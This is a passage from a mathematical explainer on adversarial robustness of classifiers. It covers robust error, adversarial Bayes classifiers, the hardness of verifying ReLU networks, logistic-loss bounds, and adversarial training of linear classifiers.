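The equation also implies that the robust error is never smaller than the standard error and that the two are equal at ε = 0. A low standard error does not imply a low boundary error. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and labels alternate between stripes of width ε. The classifier that follows the stripes makes no standard errors, but every input lies within ε of a stripe of the other class, so its boundary error and robust error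 are both 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has no decision boundary, and its standard and robust errors are both 50%. Zhang and colleagues use the decomposition to design TRADES, a training method that balances standard error against boundary error.

Geometrically, a negative example fails if it lies within ε of the region where the classifier predicts +1, and a positive example fails if it lies within ε of the region where the classifier predicts −1. The robust error is therefore the probability that an example lands in the opposite label's region once that region is enlarged by ε. Pydi and Jog show that the exact way of enlarging the regions matters for proofs. If the classifier predicts +1 on the interval (0, 1], the input −ε is at distance ε from the interval, but no perturbation of size at most ε moves it inside, because 0 is excluded. Authors differ on whether a negative example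 at −ε counts as a failure.

With closed balls, the enlarged region can be too irregular for the usual (Borel) theory of probability to assign it a probability. Pydi and Jog solve this problem in Euclidean space by using the larger family of Lebesgue measurable sets. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) avoids it by using open balls, which always produce an open region. If the data has a probability density, open and closed balls give the same result, because the inputs at distance exactly ε from a region have probability zero.

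### Classes closer than 2ε

Part of the robust error in the five-point example is unavoidable. The balls around −0.3 and 0.1 share every point from −0.3 to 0.1. Any label a classifier gives the shared point −0.1 is wrong for one of the two examples, so every classifier fails on at least one of them.

The same happens in any ℓp norm and any number of dimensions. If two inputs with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. Pydi and Jog conclude that a robust error of zero is possible only if the two classes are at least 2ε apart. The standard error, by contrast, can be zero whenever the classes don't overlap, even if the gap between them is tiny.

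The unavoidable error depends on how much of the data is in conflict. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate it exactly for equally common classes. Suppose we pair as much of the positive class as possible with the negative class, using each bit of probability once and pairing two inputs only if their balls overlap. If a share m of each class can be paired this way, the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve is m/2. In the striped example, every stripe can be paired with its neighbour, so m = 1 and the minimum is 1/2, which a classifier that always answers +1 achieves.

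This pairing is an optimal transport problem, a search for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, in which moving costs nothing between inputs with overlapping balls and 1 otherwise. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) expresses the share that stays unpaired, 1 − m, as the largest possible value of

P(A | class +1) − P(A enlarged by 2ε | class −1)

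over all closed regions A. Positive examples in A can pair only with negative examples within 2ε of A, so any excess of the first probability over the second has to stay unpaired.

With a finite number of examples, we can find the lowest robust error by counting how many conflicting pairs can be formed without using any example twice. In the five-point example, the only conflicts are between −0.3 and 0.1 and between −0.3 and −0.5, whose balls overlap from −0.7 to −0.1. Both pairs use −0.3, so only one can be formed at a time, and the lowest robust error is 1/5. A classifier that answers +1 above −1.2 and −1 below it achieves this error, since it gets −0.3 wrong and every other ball right.

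*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) covers problems with more than two classes. Calculating the minimum robust loss then involves conflicts among whole groups of classes, which takes a lot of computation as the groups grow. Ignoring the larger groups still gives a valid lower bound, though it may be weaker. Since the minimum is over all classifiers, no neural network can have a lower robust loss.

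Unavoidable conflicts don't seem to explain most of the robust error of trained networks. Bhagoji and colleagues compared robustly trained networks with the theoretical minimum on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and found that the gap between the two widened as the radius grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Yang and others for the view that many real tasks have well-separated classes.

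However, this evidence concerns only the images in a dataset, and a finite set of images can be well separated even if the distribution it was drawn from is not. Some of the altered CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined looked to people like another class, although they were within 8/255 of the originals. If such images also occur naturally with their new labels, the classes are closer than they appear in the test set.

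Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that robust learning can be hard even when some linear classifier separates the data with zero robust error. For certain distributions of this kind with d features, any learning method has an expected robust error of at least order d/n after n training examples, whereas a standard method reaches a standard error of order 1/n. The dependence on d disappears if the gap between the classes is wider than robustness requires.

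### The adversarial Bayes classifier

The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable label at each input and has the lowest possible standard error. An adversarial Bayes classifier has the lowest possible robust error for the same data and a given ε, and there may be more than one. In the five-point example, a classifier that answers −1 below −1, +1 between −1 and −0.4, −1 between −0.4 and 0, and +1 above 0 gets all five points right, but its robust error is 3/5. The adversarial Bayes classifier with a single boundary at −1.2 gets one point wrong, but its robust error is only 1/5.

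For data with a smooth density, the difference is less drastic. Take a straight boundary with the positive class mostly on the left. The Bayes classifier puts the boundary where the two classes are equally dense. Under attack, moving the boundary slightly changes the loss on positive examples a distance ε to its left and negative examples a distance ε to its right, so the adversarial Bayes classifier puts the boundary where those two densities are equal. If one density falls as steeply as the other rises, the boundary stays where it was. If the positive density falls three times as steeply as the negative one rises, the boundary moves ε/2 to the right.

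The attack can also change the direction of the optimal boundary. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of two normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same covariance. Suppose there are two independent features with variance 1, whose means for the positive class are 1 and 0.3, and an ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.4. The attacker can push the second feature's mean past zero, but can only move the first feature's mean closer to zero.

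| | Weights on the two features | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 1 and 0.3 | 14.8% | 29.3% |
| Adversarial Bayes classifier | 1 and 0 | 15.9% | 27.4% |

Ignoring the second feature rotates the boundary by about 17 degrees, which lowers standard accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 1.9 points.

Curved boundaries also move because a shorter boundary leaves fewer inputs close enough for a perturbation to push across it. When ε is small, the boundary error is roughly proportional to ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data there. Moving the boundary a small distance t from its most accurate position adds standard error that grows only with t², because the two labels are almost equally probable there.

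Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) use this balance in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* to estimate how far the boundary moves. If the positive region of the Bayes classifier is a disc, shrinking it shortens the boundary, and the best reduction in radius is proportional to ε. If the region has a right-angled corner, rounding the corner over a distance r removes boundary error proportional to εr and adds standard error proportional to r³. The two balance when r is proportional to √ε, so reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces r only by a factor of 10.

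These are heuristic calculations for two simple shapes, but Morris and colleagues also prove matching upper limits. Within any bounded part of the input space, the two classifiers' positive regions are at most a constant times √ε apart if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε apart if it is smooth. This distance is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other. The proof requires that the densities vary continuously and that the advantage of the more probable class grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

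The theorem doesn't contradict the striped example, where following the most accurate boundary leads to a robust error of 100%. The stripes have abrupt edges, which the theorem excludes, and they become narrower as ε shrinks, whereas Morris and colleagues keep the data distribution fixed while ε goes to zero. Their result describes small perturbations of a given problem and doesn't rule out a severe conflict at a particular radius.

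The theorem is also hard to apply to images. An earlier limit, proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), was practically useless for them. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates and ε = 8/255, ε^(1/(d+2)) is about 0.999. The new exponents don't depend on d, but the constants do. In the smooth case, the constant is typically proportional to d, and d·ε is about 96 for CIFAR-10, whose pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Unless the remaining factor is very small, the theorem doesn't restrict where the boundary can move.

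Morris and colleagues prove the same rates with high probability for classifiers fitted to a finite sample, but only if the sample has a point in nearly every ball of radius about ε². With ten features and ε = 0.1, that requires on the order of 10²⁰ examples.

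## Why is the logistic loss minimised in its place?

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters in small steps whose direction comes from the gradient of the loss. The robust 0-1 loss has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until an example crosses from right to wrong. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, notes that the derivative of such a function is zero wherever it exists. The logistic loss provides a useful gradient. However, computing the robust loss exactly, even for a fixed classifier, means searching the ball of allowed perturbations for the worst one, and the logistic loss does not make that search easier.

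### A loss without a slope

Take the five labelled points from the previous section, with radius 0.4, and let the classifier be f(x) = x − t, so that training only has to choose the threshold t. The robust error then depends on t as follows:

| Threshold t | Robust error |
|---|---|
| −1.6 or less | 2/5 |
| between −1.6 and −0.9 | 1/5 |
| from −0.9 to just below −0.3 | 2/5 |
| from −0.3 to 0.1 | 3/5 |
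| between 0.1 and 0.4 | 2/5 |
| 0.4 or more | 3/5 |

At t = 0 the robust error is 3/5, and small changes to t don't change it. Larger steps don't reliably help. A step to t = 0.2 lowers the error to 2/5, but from there the error rises to 3/5 in both directions, and it falls below 2/5 only between −1.6 and −0.9. With one parameter, one can try every interval, but this is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters.

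The average robust logistic loss at t = 0 is 0.707, and its derivative is about 0.2, so lowering t reduces the loss. Following the gradient leads to a minimum at t = −0.905, where the robust error is 1/5, the lowest that any classifier can achieve on these points. This minimum is only about 0.005 below −0.9, where the interval with this error ends.

### Minimising errors is hard even without an attacker

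At ε = 0 the robust error is the standard error, so any general method for minimising the robust error would also have to minimise the standard error, which is NP-hard for linear classifiers when some labels are wrong. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) gives the strongest result. It concerns yes-or-no features and monomials, which are simple rules that require some features to be present and others absent. For example, a spam filter might flag emails that contain "prize" and "click" but not "meeting". A linear classifier can express this rule by adding 1 for each of the first two words, subtracting 1 for the third, and flagging the email if the total is at least 2.

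Feldman and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51% of the examples, even when some monomial is right on 99% of them. The same holds for percentages still closer to 50 and 100. Always predicting the more common label is right at least half the time, so unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a linear classifier noticeably better than one that ignores the input. Amaldi and Kann had earlier shown that getting within a factor of 261/262 of the best possible accuracy is NP-hard, and later work had lowered that factor to just over 1/2. Feldman and colleagues then showed that the problem stays this hard even when a rule as simple as a monomial fits nearly all the examples.

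Wrong labels make the problem hard. If a linear classifier fits every example, efficient methods can learn one. Efficient methods also work for monomials and linear classifiers when labels are flipped purely at random. The theorem depends on wrong labels in an unfavourable pattern, which real data may not have.

For a linear classifier, the average logistic loss is a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. But minimising this loss efficiently does not solve the NP-hard problem. The theorem applies to logistic regression because it is an efficient method that produces a linear classifier. Unless P = NP, there are datasets on which logistic regression classifies barely half the examples correctly although another linear classifier gets 99% right. For a neural network, the average logistic loss is not convex in the parameters,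 so gradient descent can still follow the gradient but is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

### Searching the ball of a neural network

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Deciding whether an ℓ∞ ball contains a misclassified input is a problem of this kind, because the ball limits each coordinate to an interval and a misclassified input has a score on the wrong side of zero.

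Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the three entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ of a clause, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds these values over all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only when the chosen values satisfy the whole formula.

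But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added units meant to exclude them, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that these units exclude none of these values. They repaired the proof with |x − 1/2|, which takes two ReLUs to compute and reaches its maximum over the interval from 0 to 1 only at the two ends. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, one output and every input confined to an interval.

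*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a shorter construction. It uses Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Each vertex i gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs per edge compute |xᵢ − xⱼ|. If the inputs are 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the sum over all edges counts the edges between the groups. Intermediate values cannot give a larger sum than the best split, because the sum is convex in each xᵢ and so each input can be moved to 0 or to 1 without lowering the sum.

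These inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every xᵢ is 0.5. Give that point the label +1 and let the score be

f(x) = k − 1/2 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The ball then contains a misclassified point exactly when some split cuts at least k edges, so a fast, exact test for errors would solve Max-Cut. Larger weights in the first layer produce the same problem in a smaller ball, so the argument does not depend on this particular radius.

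Changing the norm doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows how to convert the question for an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball into the same question for any other ℓp ball by adding layers of ReLUs to the network. If all the units are linear, the question for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ can be answered in polynomial time. Even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

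Soltanalian tests whether the hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights that training would never produce. The test adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight, for weights between −1 and 1. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently, no exact method has a polynomial expected running time for every network altered in this way. The result still begins with a network chosen to be difficult, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to check.

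It can be feasible to prove properties of small trained networks. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a naive method splits the problem for a network with 300 ReLUs into as many as 2³⁰⁰ linear problems, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. Yet Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks of this size, including robustness around certain inputs, using a solver that could ignore many of the ReLUs. The networks were prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Image classifiers are usually far larger than these networks.

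### The bound with ln 2

The logistic loss can stand in for the 0-1 loss partly because it limits how many errors there can be. At margin zero it is ln(1 + 1) = ln 2, or about 0.693, and it rises as the margin falls. Any margin of zero or less therefore gives a loss of at least ln 2. For a positive margin, the 0-1 loss is zero and the logistic loss is still positive. Hence, at every margin m,

0-1 loss ≤ ln(1 + e^(−m)) / ln 2.

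Applying this inequality to the worst-case margin of each example and averaging gives

robust error ≤ average robust logistic loss / ln 2.

If the average robust logistic loss is 0.07, the robust error is at most 0.07/0.693, or about 10%. If the average is 0.60, the limit is 87%, and above 0.693 the limit exceeds 100%, so the bound is uninformative. The bound is an equality only when every worst-case margin is either exactly zero or so large that its loss is negligible, and it is usually much looser. At the best threshold in the five-point example, the average robust logistic loss is 0.618, which limits the robust error to 89%, but the actual robust error is 20%.

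A high average logistic loss does not imply many errors. Suppose one example in a hundred has a worst-case margin of −70 and the others have very large positive margins. The average loss is about 0.70, too high for any guarantee, but the robust error is 1%.

Frank derives the same constant for data that some classifier labels without error, and the proof carries over to the adversarial case. If a classifier has zero robust error, multiplying its scores by larger and larger numbers brings the average robust logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero. On such data, minimising the loss therefore also drives the robust error to zero. When the two classes conflict, the lowest achievable average loss is above zero, and we need a separate argument to establish whether minimising the loss still minimises the robust error (the question of consistency).

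### The largest loss is at the smallest margin

The logistic loss must be more than an upper bound on the 0-1 loss to be a suitable target for an attacker. The squared loss (1 − m)² is also never below the 0-1 loss, but it grows as the margin m increases above 1. If the margins in a ball range from −0.5 to 4, the squared loss is 2.25 at m = −0.5, where the classifier is wrong, and 9 at m = 4, where it is right. An attacker who maximised the squared loss would therefore choose the point that the classifier gets right by the widest margin.

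The logistic loss avoids this because it always falls as the margin rises. Let x* be a point in the ball with the smallest margin. Every other point x′ has a margin at least as large, so its logistic loss is no larger than the loss at x*. The largest loss in the ball is therefore the loss at the worst-case margin:

max ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x′))) = ln(1 + e^(−min y·f(x′))), over ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε.

Awasthi and colleagues state this equality for every loss that never increases with the margin and credit it to Yin and others (2019). The logistic loss is strictly decreasing, so conversely, any point with the largest loss has the smallest margin. If the ball contains any misclassified point, the point with the largest logistic loss is also misclassified. An attacker who maximises the logistic loss therefore also maximises the 0-1 loss.

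For the example at −0.3 with label −1 and threshold 0, the ball runs from −0.7 to 0.1. The 0-1 loss is 0 from −0.7 up to the boundary and 1 from there to 0.1, so its gradient at the starting point is zero and gives no direction to move in. The logistic loss rises steadily from left to right and reaches its maximum of 0.744 at 0.1, where the classifier errs. In general, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the input equals the gradient of the margin m multiplied by −1/(1 + e^m), so the loss grows fastest in the direction in which the margin shrinks fastest.

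The equality also implies that switching to the logistic loss cannot make an exact search easier. The largest logistic loss in the ball is at least ln 2 if and only if the ball contains an error. Any efficient way of computing that maximum would therefore give an efficient way of deciding whether the ball contains an error, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) object to attacks that maximise an upper bound on the error, because even the best solution may fail to produce a misclassified input. The objection is correct for the squared loss and can also apply to cross-entropy with more than two classes. It does not apply to the exact maximum of the logistic loss with two classes, because that loss depends only on the margin and always falls as the margin rises.

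### Why the minimisers can differ

For a given classifier and perturbation ball, some point in the ball maximises both losses. But when the losses are averaged over many examples, as in training, they can rank classifiers differently, because the logistic loss depends on the value of each worst-case margin and the 0-1 loss only on its sign.

Moving the negative point at −2 to −1.9 is enough to separate the two minimisers in the five-point example. Any threshold between −1.5 and −0.9 still achieves a robust error of 1/5. But the threshold that minimises the average robust logistic loss moves from −0.905 to −0.884, just outside that interval, where the robust error is 2/5. The moved point was safe from attack before and after, but its smaller worst-case margin made its loss more sensitive to the threshold, which shifted the minimum to the right.

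In the *Corrigendum to* their paper on adversarially robust classification, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) illustrate a larger difference with two other losses. They compare the best linear classifiers under a hinge loss, which is convex and keeps growing as the margin falls, and a ramp loss, which levels off. An attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 could push 10.4% of the examples across the hinge classifier's boundary, compared with 1.2% for the ramp classifier. The hinge classifier made fewer errors on unperturbed examples but more under attack.

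Bao and colleagues explain that convex losses favour scores near zero where the two labels are almost equally likely. The logistic loss is convex and behaves in the same way. If both labels have probability 1/2, the expected loss at score s is

½ ln(1 + e^(−s)) + ½ ln(1 + e^s),

which is lowest at s = 0. A score close to zero is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about the label, but it can leave the decision boundary within an attacker's reach.

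### When the search stops short

The bound with ln 2 holds for the largest loss in each ball, which attacks on neural networks may not find. The Max-Cut construction gives a small example. For a square with vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order and k = 4, the score is 3.5 minus the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the four edges. The input (0, 1, 0, 1) puts opposite vertices in the same group, which cuts all four edges, so its score is −0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong.

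Suppose a gradient search starts at (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6). Since x₂ and x₄ lie between x₁ and x₃, the sum equals 2(x₃ − x₁), and small changes to x₂ or x₄ have no effect. The search lowers x₁ to 0, raises x₃ to 1 and stops with a sum of 2 and a score of 1.5. No nearby point in the ball has a lower score. The search returns a loss of 0.201, while the true maximum is 0.974. Dividing 0.201 by ln 2 gives 0.29, which is not a valid upper bound on the robust 0-1 loss, because the ball contains an error and that loss is therefore 1. A valid bound below 1 would prove the input safe, since the loss can only be 0 or 1.

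The same problem affects averages. If an attack finds an average loss of 0.07, the robust error may still be higher than 10%, because the average of the true maxima may be higher. A different starting point or more steps may find a larger loss, but failing to find one does not prove that the attack has reached the maximum.

A valid guarantee requires an upper bound on the true maximum loss, such as the one obtained by carrying intervals through the network, but this bound can be too high. For a triangle with k = 3, no split cuts more than two edges, so the score never falls below 0.5 and the largest logistic loss is 0.474. The interval method allows all six ReLUs to reach 1 at once, which no input can achieve. It therefore gives a lower bound of −3.5 on the score and an upper bound of 3.53 on the loss, and fails to certify an input that no attack in the ball can break.

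## What happens when the classifier is linear?

A linear classifier has the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries of w and x, and b is a constant called the intercept. For such a classifier, a short formula gives both robust losses exactly, without a search of the perturbation ball, and makes training on the robust logistic loss a convex problem. This training can still return a useless classifier when a good one exists, and with few examples it can raise the robust error.

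### The worst-case margin

A perturbation r changes the margin by y(w·r), and Hölder's inequality limits the size of this change:

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖q · ‖r‖p.

Here the ℓq norm is again the dual of the ℓp norm. The attacker can therefore lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖q, and in every norm some perturbation lowers it by exactly that much. An ℓ∞ attacker, as before, moves each feature by ε in the harmful direction. An ℓ2 attacker moves the input at a right angle to the decision boundary. An ℓ1 attacker spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. Hence

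worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖q.

In the five-point example the only weight was 1 and ε was 0.4, which is why each worst-case margin was 0.4 below the margin.

With two features the choice of norm starts to matter. Take w = (2, −1), b = 0 and the input (1, 0.5) with label +1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the logistic loss is 0.201. At ε = 0.6, the three attackers achieve the following:

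| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of w | Perturbed input | Worst-case margin | Robust 0-1 loss | Robust logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.554 |
| ℓ2 | 2.24 | (0.46, 0.77) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.617 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 | (0.4, 1.1) | −0.3 | 1 | 0.854 |

Because the logistic loss always falls as the margin rises, inserting the worst-case margin gives the robust logistic loss:

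average of ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖q)).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for ℓ∞ attacks, where the norm is ‖w‖1. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) gives the general version for any convex, decreasing loss.

The attacker's best perturbation depends on the label but not on x, so one fixed shift per class does as much damage as choosing a perturbation for each input separately. The ℓp distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖q, so checking whether an example is a robust error takes hardly longer than computing its score. The same check is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Even for a linear classifier, finding the weights with the lowest robust error is NP-hard in general.

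Under an ℓ∞ attack, the loss of margin grows with the number of features. If 784 pixels have weights of average size 0.05, changing each pixel by 0.25 lowers the margin by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.25. The perturbation was the pattern of signs of the weights, which had no connection with 3s or 7s that a human viewer could see.

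### A norm penalty inside the loss

Adding a penalty λ‖w‖1 to the average loss is a common way to keep weights small, and the robust logistic loss resembles it. But the robust loss has its norm inside the logarithm, where its influence depends on how well the classifier already does. If we hold the ordinary margin fixed and increase ‖w‖q, an example's robust loss rises at the rate

ε / (1 + e^m), where m is its worst-case margin.

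The pressure to shrink the weights is 0.007ε at a worst-case margin of 5, 0.5ε at zero and 0.88ε at −2. It nearly vanishes for examples that are safe from attack by a wide margin and is strongest for those that an attack can cause the classifier to get wrong. A penalty outside the loss exerts the same pressure λ at every margin.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the penalty inside the loss can disappear if a model becomes confident enough, but that adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that already fits its training data poorly. They also found that an ℓ1 penalty added outside the loss needs a coefficient much smaller than ε. On MNIST, adversarial training at ε = 0.25 worked well for their neural networks, while an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with λ = 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%. Smaller values of λ allowed the network to train but brought no benefit.

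The two methods can coincide when the loss is exponential, e^(−m), because the attack then multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, e^(ε‖w‖q). For this loss, *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that if ε is too large for any linear classifier to withstand the attack on all the training examples, robust training has the same solution as ordinary training with an outside penalty of some strength λ. The logistic loss has no such common factor, so the attack changes the relative influence of the examples and the two solutions generally differ.

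### Data that a linear classifier can separate under attack

A dataset is robustly separable if some linear classifier gives every training example a positive worst-case margin. Scaling up that classifier's scores brings the robust logistic loss closer and closer to zero, so no finite weights minimise it. Gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, so the trained classifier depends on the direction in which they grow.

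In ordinary training with b = 0, that direction is the maximum-margin direction, as Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018. Among all weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, it makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible. Li and colleagues proved the corresponding result for adversarial training, in which the weights approach the robust maximum-margin direction. This is the w that solves

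maximise the smallest value of y(w·x) − ε‖w‖q, subject to ‖w‖2 = 1.

Their proof uses the exponential loss, and they note that the analysis extends to the logistic loss.

For an ℓ2 attacker, q is 2 and the subtracted term is ε for every permitted w, so the robust direction is the same as the ordinary one. Adversarial training reaches it much faster, though. Li and colleagues prove that after T steps the error in the direction is at most about 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, if ε is chosen to suit the planned number of steps. In ordinary training, the error shrinks only like 1/ln T.

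*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) finds a similar advantage in the number of steps needed to put every training example at least ε from the boundary. Let γ be the largest distance from the boundary that any linear classifier achieves for all the examples at once. Adversarial training by gradient descent needs a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), whereas ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many. The paper shows that the robust logistic loss falls at a rate of about (ln t)²/t after t steps. Once the average loss over n examples drops below (ln 2)/n, no example can have a loss of ln 2 or more, so every example is more than ε from the boundary. An ordinary logistic loss that small only guarantees that the examples are on the correct side.

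Charles and colleagues also studied training that minimises the 0-1 loss instead. In each round, the learner may choose any linear classifier that correctly classifies the training data and every adversarial example found so far. The attacker then adds new adversarial examples against that classifier. With only two training points, an unlucky sequence of choices can keep the boundary close to them for a number of rounds exponential in the number of features. Every allowed classifier has zero 0-1 loss, so minimising that loss does not favour a larger margin, whereas minimising the logistic loss does.

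Under ℓ∞ attacks, the robust direction usually differs from the ordinary one. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses a dataset of two examples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with ε = 1/4. The attacker can reduce the second feature of the first example to zero, so a positive weight on that feature adds nothing to the example's worst-case margin.

| | Ordinary direction | Robust direction |
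|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.894, 0.447) | (1, 0) |
| Smallest margin | 0.559 | 0.5 |
| Smallest worst-case margin at ε = 1/4 | 0.224 | 0.25 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | 0.417 | 0.5 |

Both directions have zero robust error at ε = 1/4, so the robust 0-1 loss does not distinguish between them. The robust direction would keep zero robust error up to a radius just below 0.5, compared with just below 0.417 for the ordinary direction.

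In this dataset the robust direction also has the largest possible ℓ∞ distance to the boundary, but that is not true in general. The attacker's norm enters through ‖w‖1, while gradient descent measures the length of w in the ℓ2 norm. For a single example (1, 0.9) with label +1 and ε = 0.25, the robust maximum-margin direction is (0.756, 0.655), which puts the boundary at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.95 from the example. The weights (1, 0) would increase that distance to 1.

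### Slow convergence and large steps

Li and colleagues had proved convergence under ℓ∞ attacks only for step sizes that become exponentially small as the number of features grows. Feng and Paudice prove it for every constant step size. They also show that the distance between the normalised weights and the robust direction shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

ln ln t / ln t.

On the two-example dataset, the distance divided by this expression approaches 1, so no better general rate is possible. Only the second example increases the second weight, and its effect weakens as its margin grows. To leading order, the first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, so the ratio of the second to the first goes to zero extremely slowly. Ignoring lower-order corrections, the formula gives a distance of 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, compared with 0.46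 for the ordinary direction. The limiting direction may therefore poorly describe a classifier whose training stops after a realistic number of steps.

Larger steps speed up ordinary logistic regression on separable data. Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the loss may go up and down at first but eventually decreases steadily. After T steps, the loss can fall to about 1/T² if the step size is proportional to T, compared with about 1/T for small steps.

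Feng and Paudice prove that neither property carries over to ℓ∞ adversarial training. For any ε between 0 and 2 and any T above 64/ε, they construct a robustly separable dataset on which, whatever the step size, the loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on ε. If training continues forever, the loss on this dataset rises infinitely often.

The dataset has one example, whose first feature is 2. Its other 16T⁴ features each equal 1/(4T²), which is less than ε. The best classifier uses only the first feature and has a worst-case margin of 2 − ε. But the ℓ1 norm pushes the weight on each small feature towards zero with the same force however small that weight is, so these weights overshoot and oscillate around zero. When the step size η is large, the first feature adds at most 4ηT to the worst-case margin, while the others together subtract at least ηεT²/2. When η is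 very small, the weights hardly move in the time available, and the loss stays near ln 2.

This result concerns the worst dataset for each T. On any fixed robustly separable dataset, the loss still falls at a rate of about 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. The construction is also extreme, since with ε = 1 and T = 100 it needs 1.6 billion features. The result rules out a general guarantee for large steps but doesn't imply that large steps fail on ordinary data.

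### When no linear classifier withstands the attack

Whether a dataset is robustly separable depends partly on how many examples there are per feature. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi study two normally distributed classes as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. The data are almost certainly robustly separable below a certain ratio of examples to features, and almost certainly not above it. This threshold depends on the class means, the covariance, ε and the norm.

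The effect of robust training on standard accuracy in their model also depends on the norm. In the separable case, training against ℓ2 attacks doesn't change standard accuracy, as expected if the direction of w stays the same, while training against ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks lowers it. In the non-separable case, training against ℓ2 attacks raises standard accuracy. Training against ℓ∞ attacks also raises it when the radius is small, but lowers it once the radius is large enough.

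Non-separable data allow a worse outcome, in which every weight is zero. Set b = 0 and let a be the average of y·x over the training examples. At w = 0 all the margins are zero, and the logistic loss has slope −1/2 there. Moving the weights a small distance s in a direction u therefore changes the average robust logistic loss by approximately

(s/2) · (ε‖u‖q − u·a).

The loss is convex, so w = 0 minimises it exactly when this change is never negative. By Hölder's inequality, the largest value of u·a over all u with ‖u‖q = 1 is ‖a‖p. The condition is therefore

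‖average of y·x‖p ≤ ε.

If the classes are equally common, a is half the difference between their means. The condition then holds exactly when the attacker can shift the two classes until their means coincide, regardless of how many individual examples the attacker can't get misclassified.

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved a related result for linear classifiers with three or more classes. Beyond some radius, zero weights minimise the robust cross-entropy, so the trained classifier gives every input the same answer. With two classes and no intercept, the condition above gives that radius exactly.

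Even a small radius can make robust training return w = 0. Consider an original example with 20 points on a line and ε = 0.5. Nine positive examples are at 1 and one is at −6, while nine negative examples are at −1 and one is at 6. The product y·x is 1 for eighteen of the points and −6 for the other two, so its average is (18 − 12)/20 = 0.3. This is less than ε, so robust training returns w = 0.

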